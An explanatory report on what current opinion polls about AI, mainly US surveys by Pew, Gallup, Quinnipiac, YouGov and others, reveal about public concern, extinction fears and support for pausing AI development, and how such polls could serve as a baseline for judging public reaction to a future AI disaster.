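# What current opinion polls on AI can tell us about public reaction to an AI disaster

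## What a baseline is and what it can predict

Opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) measure how people feel about the technology, whom they trust to control it and what they want governments to do about it. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan US research organisation, has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited.

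All of those answers came before any AI disaster, meaning an event that does serious harm and that people widely blame on an AI system or its makers. A failed attempt by an AI to seize control would count. So would a fatal breakdown of an AI system that ran part of a power grid, if the public blamed the AI for the deaths. If nobody connected the deaths to the AI, there would be no reason to expect opinion about AI to change.

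The baseline is the state of public opinion before an AI disaster, and researchers judge any later change against it. Anyone planning for a disaster needs it in advance because people often misremember their past opinions. Lipps (2021) warns in *Panel Surveys*, a guide to survey method, that recall errors are common when people are asked about past subjective states, while they report past jobs and family events more accurately. A government that knows which measures most people already favour can also guess which demands it would face in the first week after a disaster.

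An attitude hardens when it becomes more intense, more certain or more resistant to change, whether or not more people hold it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a small example of opposition both spreading and hardening without a disaster. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of US adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. All of the growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31 to 44 percent, while the share "somewhat" opposed slipped from 18 to 16 percent.

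### Who answers, and how often

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, which makes it possible to calculate the sampling error. For example, Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and, within each household, recruits the adult with the next birthday. Not everyone selected takes part. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 12 percent of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 74 percent of those then invited agreed to join the panel, 40 percent of the joiners were still active in June 2026, and 86 percent of the members sampled that month responded. Together, these rates leave about 3 percent of the original selection. Weighting, which gives more influence to the answers of underrepresented groups, partly corrects for this nonresponse.

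An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, such as people who signed up through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels with 28 facts known from government data, using nearly 30,000 interviews from 2021. The probability-based panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was about 11 points.

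Much of that error seems to come from people who click "yes" to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8 percent of adults answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, against 1 or 2 percent on the random panels. Such careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When a random panel was asked the same question, 3 percent agreed. An opt-in figure for some drastic step against AI is therefore suspect if the question invites a simple "yes". Opt-in polls are more reliable for comparing one firm's results on the same question over time, because a constant bias cancels out.

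Random panels may exaggerate how many people would act on their views after a disaster, because people who join these panels are more politically engaged than people who don't. All three random panels in the 2021 test overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, and the opt-in samples came closer.

Pollsters can track change in two ways. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample the same question each time. Quinnipiac University (2026), which dials random telephone numbers, did this in March 2026 when it repeated some of the questions on AI use from its April 2025 poll. In a panel study, pollsters question the same people more than once, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center did with 1,241 adults in the spring and summer of 2026. Only a panel study can show who changed their mind. But Lipps explains that people drop out of panels, often those whose lives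 are changing, and that repeated questioning can alter the answers of those who stay.

Although Pew surveys people from a panel, its series on the AI question works much like a repeated cross-section for tracking opinion. The panel is a standing pool of recruits from which Pew draws a sample for each survey, and Pew publishes the results as separate snapshots.

With either design, the question has to stay the same. Roser compares five US probability surveys, and the share of people favourable to AI varies widely with the wording. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37 percent chose it and 9 percent were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said more good. If one of these questions were used as a baseline and the other after a disaster, the results would differ by 25 points even if opinion had not changed.

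### Two things to predict

Today's polls might predict two different things about the public's reaction to an AI disaster. One is the level of opinion, such as the percentage of people who will want AI development stopped a month after the event. The other is whether the people who want it stopped will be the ones who were already worried. A baseline can predict one of these very well and fail to predict the other.

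A simple model separates them. Score each person's attitude as a distance from the baseline average, so that the average before the event is zero. Then, for person $i$,

$$\text{after}_i = s + c \times \text{before}_i + u_i$$

Here $s$ is the shift, the change in the population's average attitude. The carry-over, $c$, is the share of an earlier difference between two people that remains after the event. If $c$ is 1, someone who started 10 points above a neighbour can expect to end 10 points above. Individual change, $u_i$, is everything that moved this person and not the others, and it averages out to zero.

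Researchers usually report carry-over as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that later answers rise in a straight line with earlier ones, and 0 means that the two have no straight-line relationship. The correlation falls when people's answers change by very different amounts, but it stays the same when everyone's answers shift equally.

Five invented respondents show how far apart the two quantities can be. Each rates their support for halting AI development from 0 to 100 before and after an event. The table shows their ratings for two imaginary events.

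| Respondent | Before | After a general alarm | After a reshuffle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 42 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 49 | 10 |
| Carla | 30 | 58 | 30 |
| Dev | 40 | 69 | 50 |
| Ella | 50 | 82 | 20 |
| **Average** | **30** | **60** | **30** |
| **Correlation with "before"** | | **0.99** | **0.00** |

In the general alarm, the shift is 30 points and $c$ is 1. Ann began 20 points below the average of 30, so the model puts her at 30 + 30 − 20 = 40, and an individual change of +2 takes her to 42. The order of the five people stays the same, so someone could have used the baseline to rank them correctly, but not to predict that the average would double. If a pollster counts everyone above 50 as a supporter of a halt, support rises from none of the five to three.

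In the reshuffle, by contrast, a forecast of "no change" gets the average exactly right, but knowing where Ella stood beforehand doesn't help predict where she ends up. A repeated cross-section would show no change.

Researchers who follow children as they grow up make the same distinction. In *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, Hawes, Littlefield and colleagues (2025) separate "mean-level" change from "rank-order" stability. Their example is a pupil who becomes much more disengaged from school between sixth and eighth grade but is still the least disengaged in the class, because everyone else has become more disengaged too.

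Real answers about AI fall between the two imaginary cases. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel, the correlation between spring and summer views on local data centres was 0.55, and opposition rose by about 12 points. The correlation was 0.64 for views on whether AI's effect on the United States would be good or bad, and the average hardly moved. Some of the movement is surely noise, since people do not always answer the same question the same way twice, so the true carry-over is probably higher than these figures. The contrast between the two questions matters more. Over the same four months, the same people's average view shifted on one AI issue and hardly moved on the other, so there is no single $s$ for "opinion on AI".

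A poll taken before an event can't measure $s$, so $s$ has to be estimated from other evidence, mainly how opinion changed after earlier disasters. Even then, the raw change in the average may mislead, because some of it might have happened without the disaster. In an example from Lipps, people who lose their jobs report a 2-point fall in wellbeing, but people who kept theirs report a 1-point fall over the same period, so unemployment accounts for only 1 of the 2 points. After a disaster that the whole country hears about, there is no unaffected group to compare with. The best available substitute is several baseline polls, which show where opinion was already heading.

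A baseline and a single follow-up poll also cannot show the shape of a change, as Hawes and colleagues point out. Researchers need a third poll to distinguish opinion that is still rising from opinion that jumped and has begun to fall back.

### When a change is big enough to count

The margin of error is the range around a poll's figure that probably contains the true figure, given that the pollster surveyed only a sample of people. By convention, it is set so that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within that margin of the true figure. For a share near one half in a simple random sample of $n$ people, the margin is roughly $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, or 3 points for 1,067 people. Weighting makes it larger. For the Annenberg summer survey of 1,320 people, the formula gives 2.7 points, but the published margin is 3.5.

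Comparing two polls means allowing for error in both. The rule, as set out in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error*, is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

$$\text{margin of the difference} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

If the change between the polls is larger than this, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50 percent of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited about AI, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. A year later, the figure was 52 percent of 3,488 adults, with a margin of 1.8 points.

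$$\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.8^2} = \sqrt{2.56 + 3.24} = \sqrt{5.80} \approx 2.4$$

The 2-point rise is smaller than 2.4, so the two polls are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. It would be wrong to report that concern grew, and equally wrong to report that it certainly did not. (The figure had also been 52 percent in 2023.)

The published percentages are rounded, so the gap between them could be anything from 1 to 3 points. The formula also assumes two separate samples, but some members of a standing panel may have answered in both years. When that happens, the true margin is usually narrower, because people tend to give similar answers each time. In the Annenberg data, for example, the rise in opposition to data centres has a margin of about 4.9 points if the responses are treated as two separate samples, but about 3.6 points if the change is measured within the same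 people.

These margins limit what polls could show in the days after a disaster, because quick polls tend to be small. Two polls with margins of 3.5 points each can confirm only a shift of more than about 5 points. Margins are wider for subgroups than for the full sample. In the June 2026 survey, the margin was 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, counting those who lean towards each party, so a gap between the parties must exceed 3.8 points to be statistically significant. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* recommends looking for a pattern across many polls, because a steady shift in one direction can be good evidence even when no single change is. According to the same guide, the margin leaves out every other source of error, including awkward wording, people who are hard to reach and people who are not candid.

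### Ceilings and floors

When nearly everyone already holds an attitude, the share who hold it cannot rise much further, which is called a ceiling effect. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey in which 97 percent of US adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Even after a disaster, that share could rise by at most 3 points, which a typical poll would struggle to detect. A floor effect is the same limit on how far a share near zero can fall. Only 2 percent in the Gallup survey "fully" trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, so even a drop to zero would be hard to detect.

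The scale's upper limit also interferes with the model. If a disaster raises everyone's worry by 30 points on a 100-point scale, a person who started at 40 reaches 70, but one who started at 90 can only reach 100. The measured gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 30 because the scale stops at 100, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a real narrowing of the difference in their worry.

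A harder question leaves more room for agreement to rise. When Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, 80 percent agreed, leaving 20 points for an increase. Graded answers also help. If the Annenberg survey had offered only "support" or "oppose", it would have missed the move from "somewhat" to "strongly" opposed. When a share is already near 100 percent, this hardening of opinion may be the only change left to measure.

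## How worried people are, and about what

Fifty-two percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, so that share has a lot of room to rise. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that it has barely changed in three years.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
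| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The concerned group has grown by 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same interval, the ambivalent group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. Most of the newly concerned were probably ambivalent before, although comparing separate surveys can't prove this.

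### The jump between 2022 and 2023

Pew changed the wording of the question, but too early to explain the jump. In 2021, as Roser notes, it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. In later surveys it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The 2021 and 2022 results differ by one point, so the new wording seems to have made little difference, unless it cancelled out a real change in opinion.

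A better explanation is that AI became news. The chatbot ChatGPT came out in 2022. The following spring, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on some large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". By April 2023, the polling firm YouGov was asking Americans whether AI might end the human race.

People seem to have reacted more to what they heard about AI than to using it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, yet concern was at 52 percent in both years. The jump in concern was also slightly larger among adults aged 50 and over (16 points) than among those under 30 (13 points), even though older people use ChatGPT less.

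This evidence is circumstantial, since the trend question doesn't cover people's reasons for feeling as they do. But the episode shows that forecasts based on past polls can miss large changes. Extending the trend from 2021 to 2022 would have put concern at about 39 percent in 2023. It reached 52 percent without any AI disaster, and it has not fallen back since.

### Five questions, one direction

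Roser's comparison covers Pew's survey and four others, and in all five, negative answers outnumbered positive ones. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the United States, and Ipsos, polling for ABC News and The Washington Post, asked how good or bad AI is for society.

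The gap between negative and positive views of AI depends heavily on whether a poll offers a middle option. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent said more harm, 52 percent said equal amounts and 9 percent said more good. In the March release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had no middle option, 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good. The positive share was 25 points higher than in Gallup's poll, and the negative share 16 points higher. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, but it suggests that many people in the middle are mild optimists and that Pew's ratio of more than five concerned people to every excited one makes opinion look more lopsided than it is.

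People can be both concerned and excited about AI. When Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately, 80 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 percent were both.

Opinion still leans negative when the middle group is taken into account, because so many people are firmly pessimistic. In Pew's survey, pessimists are a majority, so they would outnumber the excited even if everyone in the middle group became excited. In Gallup's, about four in five of the people in the middle would have to side with the optimists to make the two groups equal. Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In the Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

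The trend is less consistent across surveys. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds. Gallup's figure for "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew's measure rose by only 2 points between 2025 and 2026.

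It is hard to say why, but perhaps people's feelings stayed mixed while they came to expect more harm. If an AI disaster had happened in early 2026, an analyst with only Gallup's 2025 figure as a baseline could have blamed the disaster for an 8-point rise that actually happened without one.

### Jobs, personal data and misuse

Job loss is the harm Americans most consistently expect from AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent thought it would lead to more. When Gallup asked about the next 10 years, 79 percent expected fewer jobs, up from 73 percent a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025.

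Far fewer people worry about losing their own job. Among employed Americans in the March poll, 30 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. Only 10 percent were very concerned. Pew found a similar but smaller gap in February 2026, when it asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Forty percent expected a negative impact on society and 16 percent a positive one, while 31 percent expected a negative impact on themselves and 23 percent a positive one. Much of the recorded worry is therefore about AI's effect on the country, which people may know about mainly from the news.

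Opinion also varies with what AI is used for. In the March poll, 64 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but people were almost evenly split on health care, with 45 percent expecting more harm and 43 percent more good. In Pew's February survey, 71 percent said AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent said more secure.

In September 2026, in a second release on the subject called *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent worried more about people misusing AI, and 33 percent about autonomous agents. The poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so a lack of publicity does not explain the lower figure for agents.

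But the question made people who are terrified of both pick one. When people describe their fears more freely, loss of control comes up often. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* covers an international poll by the research company Public First, in which many respondents described scenarios where AI "takes control". Job displacement and misuse by bad actors were also among the most common concerns.

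### Human extinction

Between 27 and 73 percent of Americans take the idea of extinction by AI seriously, depending on the poll. Differences in question wording probably explain much of that range.

| Question | Poll | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73 |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46 |
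| At least somewhat likely that AI will end humanity | YouGov, April 2023 | 44 |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27 |

YouGov's April 2023 polls are the most useful for comparing wordings, because the firm tested its own question. It first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier questions in that poll might have alarmed people, since one of them, about a pause in AI development, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, in which it moved the pause question after those on extinction, put AI in a list of nine possible causes of extinction and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who were concerned was again 46 percent.

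In the second poll, 10 percent said extinction by AI was impossible. The other 90 percent thought it was possible or were unsure. So a pollster who asked whether extinction was "possible" could have reported a figure about twice as high as one who asked whether people were "concerned" (46 percent) or thought it "likely" (44 percent).

AI ranked fifth among the poll's possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear weapons (66 percent of respondents were concerned), world war (66 percent), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). Since 25 percent said they were concerned about an alien invasion, some of the concern about AI is probably just as casual. Naming a specific cause also seems to create worry. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, slightly fewer than were later concerned about extinction by AI alone.

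"Concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may be concerned because they think extinction is probable, and another because they find even a tiny chance of it frightening.

The much higher figure from September 2026 doesn't show that fear of extinction has risen sharply since 2023. "Potentially threaten" human survival is a much lower bar than cause the end of the human race, and YouGov's figures come from an opt-in panel, not a random sample like Quinnipiac's. On YouGov's own question, the share concerned fell from 43 percent in November 2023, according to YouGov (2023), to 36 percent a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Pew's general measure of concern was flat over the same period.

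The lowest figure is from Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, though hardly any of them ranked AI among their top issues. That is 17 points below YouGov's 2023 figure for "likely". The difference could reflect a real decline, the restriction to registered voters or differences in question wording. The 2026 polls suggest that about a quarter of Americans expect AI to cause extinction, while most say they are concerned when a pollster asks about it.

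### The change among young adults

Pew's average has been flat since 2023, but concern has risen a lot in some age groups and fallen a lot in others. The table gives the percentage of each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
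| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups has shrunk from 19 points to 4. Any one of these figures could be off by several points, but the rise among young adults has continued for two surveys in a row. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who say AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026.

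Turnover among adults under 30 can't explain the whole rise from 31 to 55 percent, so many young adults must have changed their minds. Roughly five-twelfths of the age group is new since 2021, as some people have turned 30 and former teenagers have taken their place. If the others had not changed their minds, nearly 90 percent of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to reach 55 percent.

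Worry about jobs is a plausible reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent. In Gallup's survey it rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. Inexperience with AI is unlikely to be the reason, because Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT.

Which age group is the most worried depends on the question. In 2023, older Americans were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, but younger ones were far more worried about extinction. In YouGov's second poll that April, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found almost no age difference in general concern, with 35 percent of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) and 39 percent of baby boomers (born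 from 1946 to 1964) "very concerned" about AI. But 81 percent of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66 percent of boomers.

### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited, 42 percent were equally both and 16 percent were more excited. The United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece had the highest shares of adults who were more concerned than excited, at about half. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) lists South Korea (16 percent) and India (19 percent) at the low end.

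The American age pattern doesn't hold in most other countries. In most of the 25 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59 percent of the older group were mainly concerned, compared with 18 percent of the younger group.

In many countries, people who know more about AI tend to be more excited about it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent were more excited than concerned, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. In the United States, people who know more about AI tend to be both more excited and more concerned. Of the Americans who told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that they knew "a great deal" about AI, 44 percent were at least somewhat excited and 50 percent were very concerned. Of those who said they knew "hardly anything", 12 percent were at least somewhat excited and 31 percent were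 very concerned.

Pew has since surveyed 37 countries, and Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports growing concern in some of them. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that in the median country surveyed, 46 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 9 percent expected it to increase them and 25 percent were unsure. The United States had the third-highest share expecting job losses, at 71 percent, behind Australia and South Korea at 76 percent each. South Korea had one of the lowest levels of general concern a year earlier, so people can expect AI to reduce jobs without being mainly worried about AI.

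A Gallup survey, also of 37 countries, got more positive results than Pew's. In 34 of them, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The two surveys may not have covered the same countries, and many people abroad who chose Pew's middle answer (41 percent in the median country) could be mildly optimistic, as many in the United States seem to be. But both organisations found more worry in richer or Western countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, notes high levels of worry in the West even though optimism prevails across the 37 countries overall.

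National averages can make countries look more different than they are. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on people's views of job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in answers, and the rest was among people in the same country. Concern was highest in the Philippines on all three subjects, so national wealth alone does not explain worry about AI.

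Britain is a closer comparison for the United States. Opinium polled 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Forty-one percent said they were afraid of AI, and 24 percent agreed that it was positive for humanity. Sixty-nine percent were worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, and 57 percent believed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. As in the United States, people were calmer about their own prospects, with 38 percent of workers worried that AI would replace them.

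More people in Britain than in the US seem to have no opinion. King's compared some of its results with a US survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026. In these surveys, 28 percent of Britons and 35 percent of Americans agreed that AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those lost. But 24 percent of Britons said they didn't know, twice the American share, and fewer Britons disagreed strongly (16 percent, against 24 percent of Americans). If an AI disaster happened, a larger share of Britons than Americans would still be undecided.

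## Support for slowing, pausing or stopping AI development

People can worry about AI without wanting its development to stop. About two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and about three-quarters want companies to slow down or stop. But when polls offer both a halt and a milder option, only 20 to 30 percent choose the halt.

### From "too fast" to "never"

The least demanding question asks only about the speed of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63 percent of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a probability-sample survey of 2,140 adults by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September,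 64 percent of them said "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Pew and AP-NORC found almost the same share of people answering "too fast", but their other results differ. Sixteen percent told Pew they were not sure, while only about 1 percent gave AP-NORC no answer, and AP-NORC found more people who were content with the pace or wanted it faster. People without a firm view may lean towards "about right" when a poll doesn't let them say they are unsure. This is only a guess, because the surveys were seven months apart and news in between could also explain the difference.

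Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still not want anyone to act. In the same week as the AP-NORC survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

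77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The margin of error for the difference is about 4.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Apparently, some people who think the
 present pace is about right still choose caution when the question mentions safety.

Even "stop" in this poll means only a pause on powerful systems until a safety evaluation. A CBS News poll from earlier in September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

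Support for a halt roughly doubles when people judge it on its own. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, commissioned a survey from the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. In that survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, so many people who back a pause would probably accept a less strict policy.

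In the same survey, 30% took the most drastic position, that nobody should ever build "superhuman" AI. That position did not apply to the AI that companies sell today.

### How wording affected support for a pause in 2023

The open letter of spring 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on some large AI systems. YouGov asked about the pause in both of its April 2023 polls. The question in the first poll described the letter and quoted its warning. In the second, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings.

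| Poll and wording | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First poll: the letter and its warning | 69 | 13 |
| Second poll: no arguments | 57 | 22 |
| Second poll: the letter and its warning | 61 | 19 |
| Second poll: the letter, its warning and the critics' reply | 60 | 20 |

About 330 people saw each wording in the second poll. By the formula for a simple random sample, the margin of error is about 5.4 points for each figure and about 7.6 points for the difference between any two. The experiment was therefore too small to detect an effect of 4 points, but large enough to show that support doesn't collapse when people hear that critics think the letter overstated the risks.

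The fall from 69 to 61 percent on identical wording is harder to explain by chance. The second poll asked about the pause after several questions on human extinction, which should have raised support, if anything. The letter may have lost some of its novelty within days, or people may answer a quick three-question poll differently from a longer one.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants. Its question mentioned that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov's mentioned more than 1,000, and it included the opposing view of "other technology leaders". In an online poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023, 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it and 20 percent were neutral. Among people who took a side, support was 67 percent, compared with 75 percent for YouGov's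 balanced wording. The more neutral question may have reduced support for a pause, although the two organisations also drew on different pools of respondents.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72 percent of respondents said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and more expected AI to do good (48 percent) than harm (31 percent). Many of them probably saw a pause as a sensible precaution that would require no sacrifice from them. Rethink Priorities also warned that some answers could be "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot about a subject they have barely considered.

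Several later polls asked people to choose between caution and speed. The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that polls voters on AI risks, reported in 2023 that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that in the institute's June 2024 poll, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to a race with China. In a 2025 poll covered by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77 percent said businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23 percent favoured rapid advances.

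These questions all differ, so their results can't show a trend. But the results are all close to the 77 percent who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that companies should slow down or stop. The general preference for caution seems to have existed by 2023 and changed little since.

### Expert-level and superhuman AI

In its survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette described two kinds of future AI system to 2,000 adults, whereas most polls leave people to decide for themselves what "AI" means. "Expert-level" AI would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of work, such as treating patients or running a company's strategy. "Superhuman" AI would far exceed the best human performance in almost all mental tasks, including designing better AI.

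| Position | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never develop it, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56 | 64 |
| Ambiguous | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as fast as possible | 17 | 16 |

The 64 percent in the top row for superhuman AI includes 30 percent who answered "never" and 34 percent who would allow it once it is confirmed to be safe. A headline saying that two-thirds of Americans reject superhuman AI would therefore misdescribe about half of them.

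Most respondents also saw good reasons to build these systems. Eighty-three percent said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Sixty-seven percent said that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

People who knew more about what AI can already do were more cautious. Among those who scored highest on a test of this knowledge, 79 percent said the possibility of extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. But 52 percent of the AI and machine-learning workers in the survey supported unrestricted development.

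The description of superhuman AI probably made some respondents more cautious. It mentioned "enormous benefits", but respondents also read that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Most people would not have had that timetable in mind otherwise.

A year later, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent" AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). That is close to the 64 percent from 2025, but an answer of "oppose" doesn't show whether someone wants it never built or just not built yet.

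### What people would give up for safety

Rivalry with China is a common argument against slowing down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

That result is lopsided, but respondents weren't told that careful development would let China win, and many people seem to want both careful development and a lead over China. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal. Since 77 percent wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 46 percent must have held both views. Respondents were not asked which they would give up.

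In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. But people who consider competing with China less important may still be unwilling to lose to it, and support for slowing down might be much lower if pollsters spelled out that possibility.

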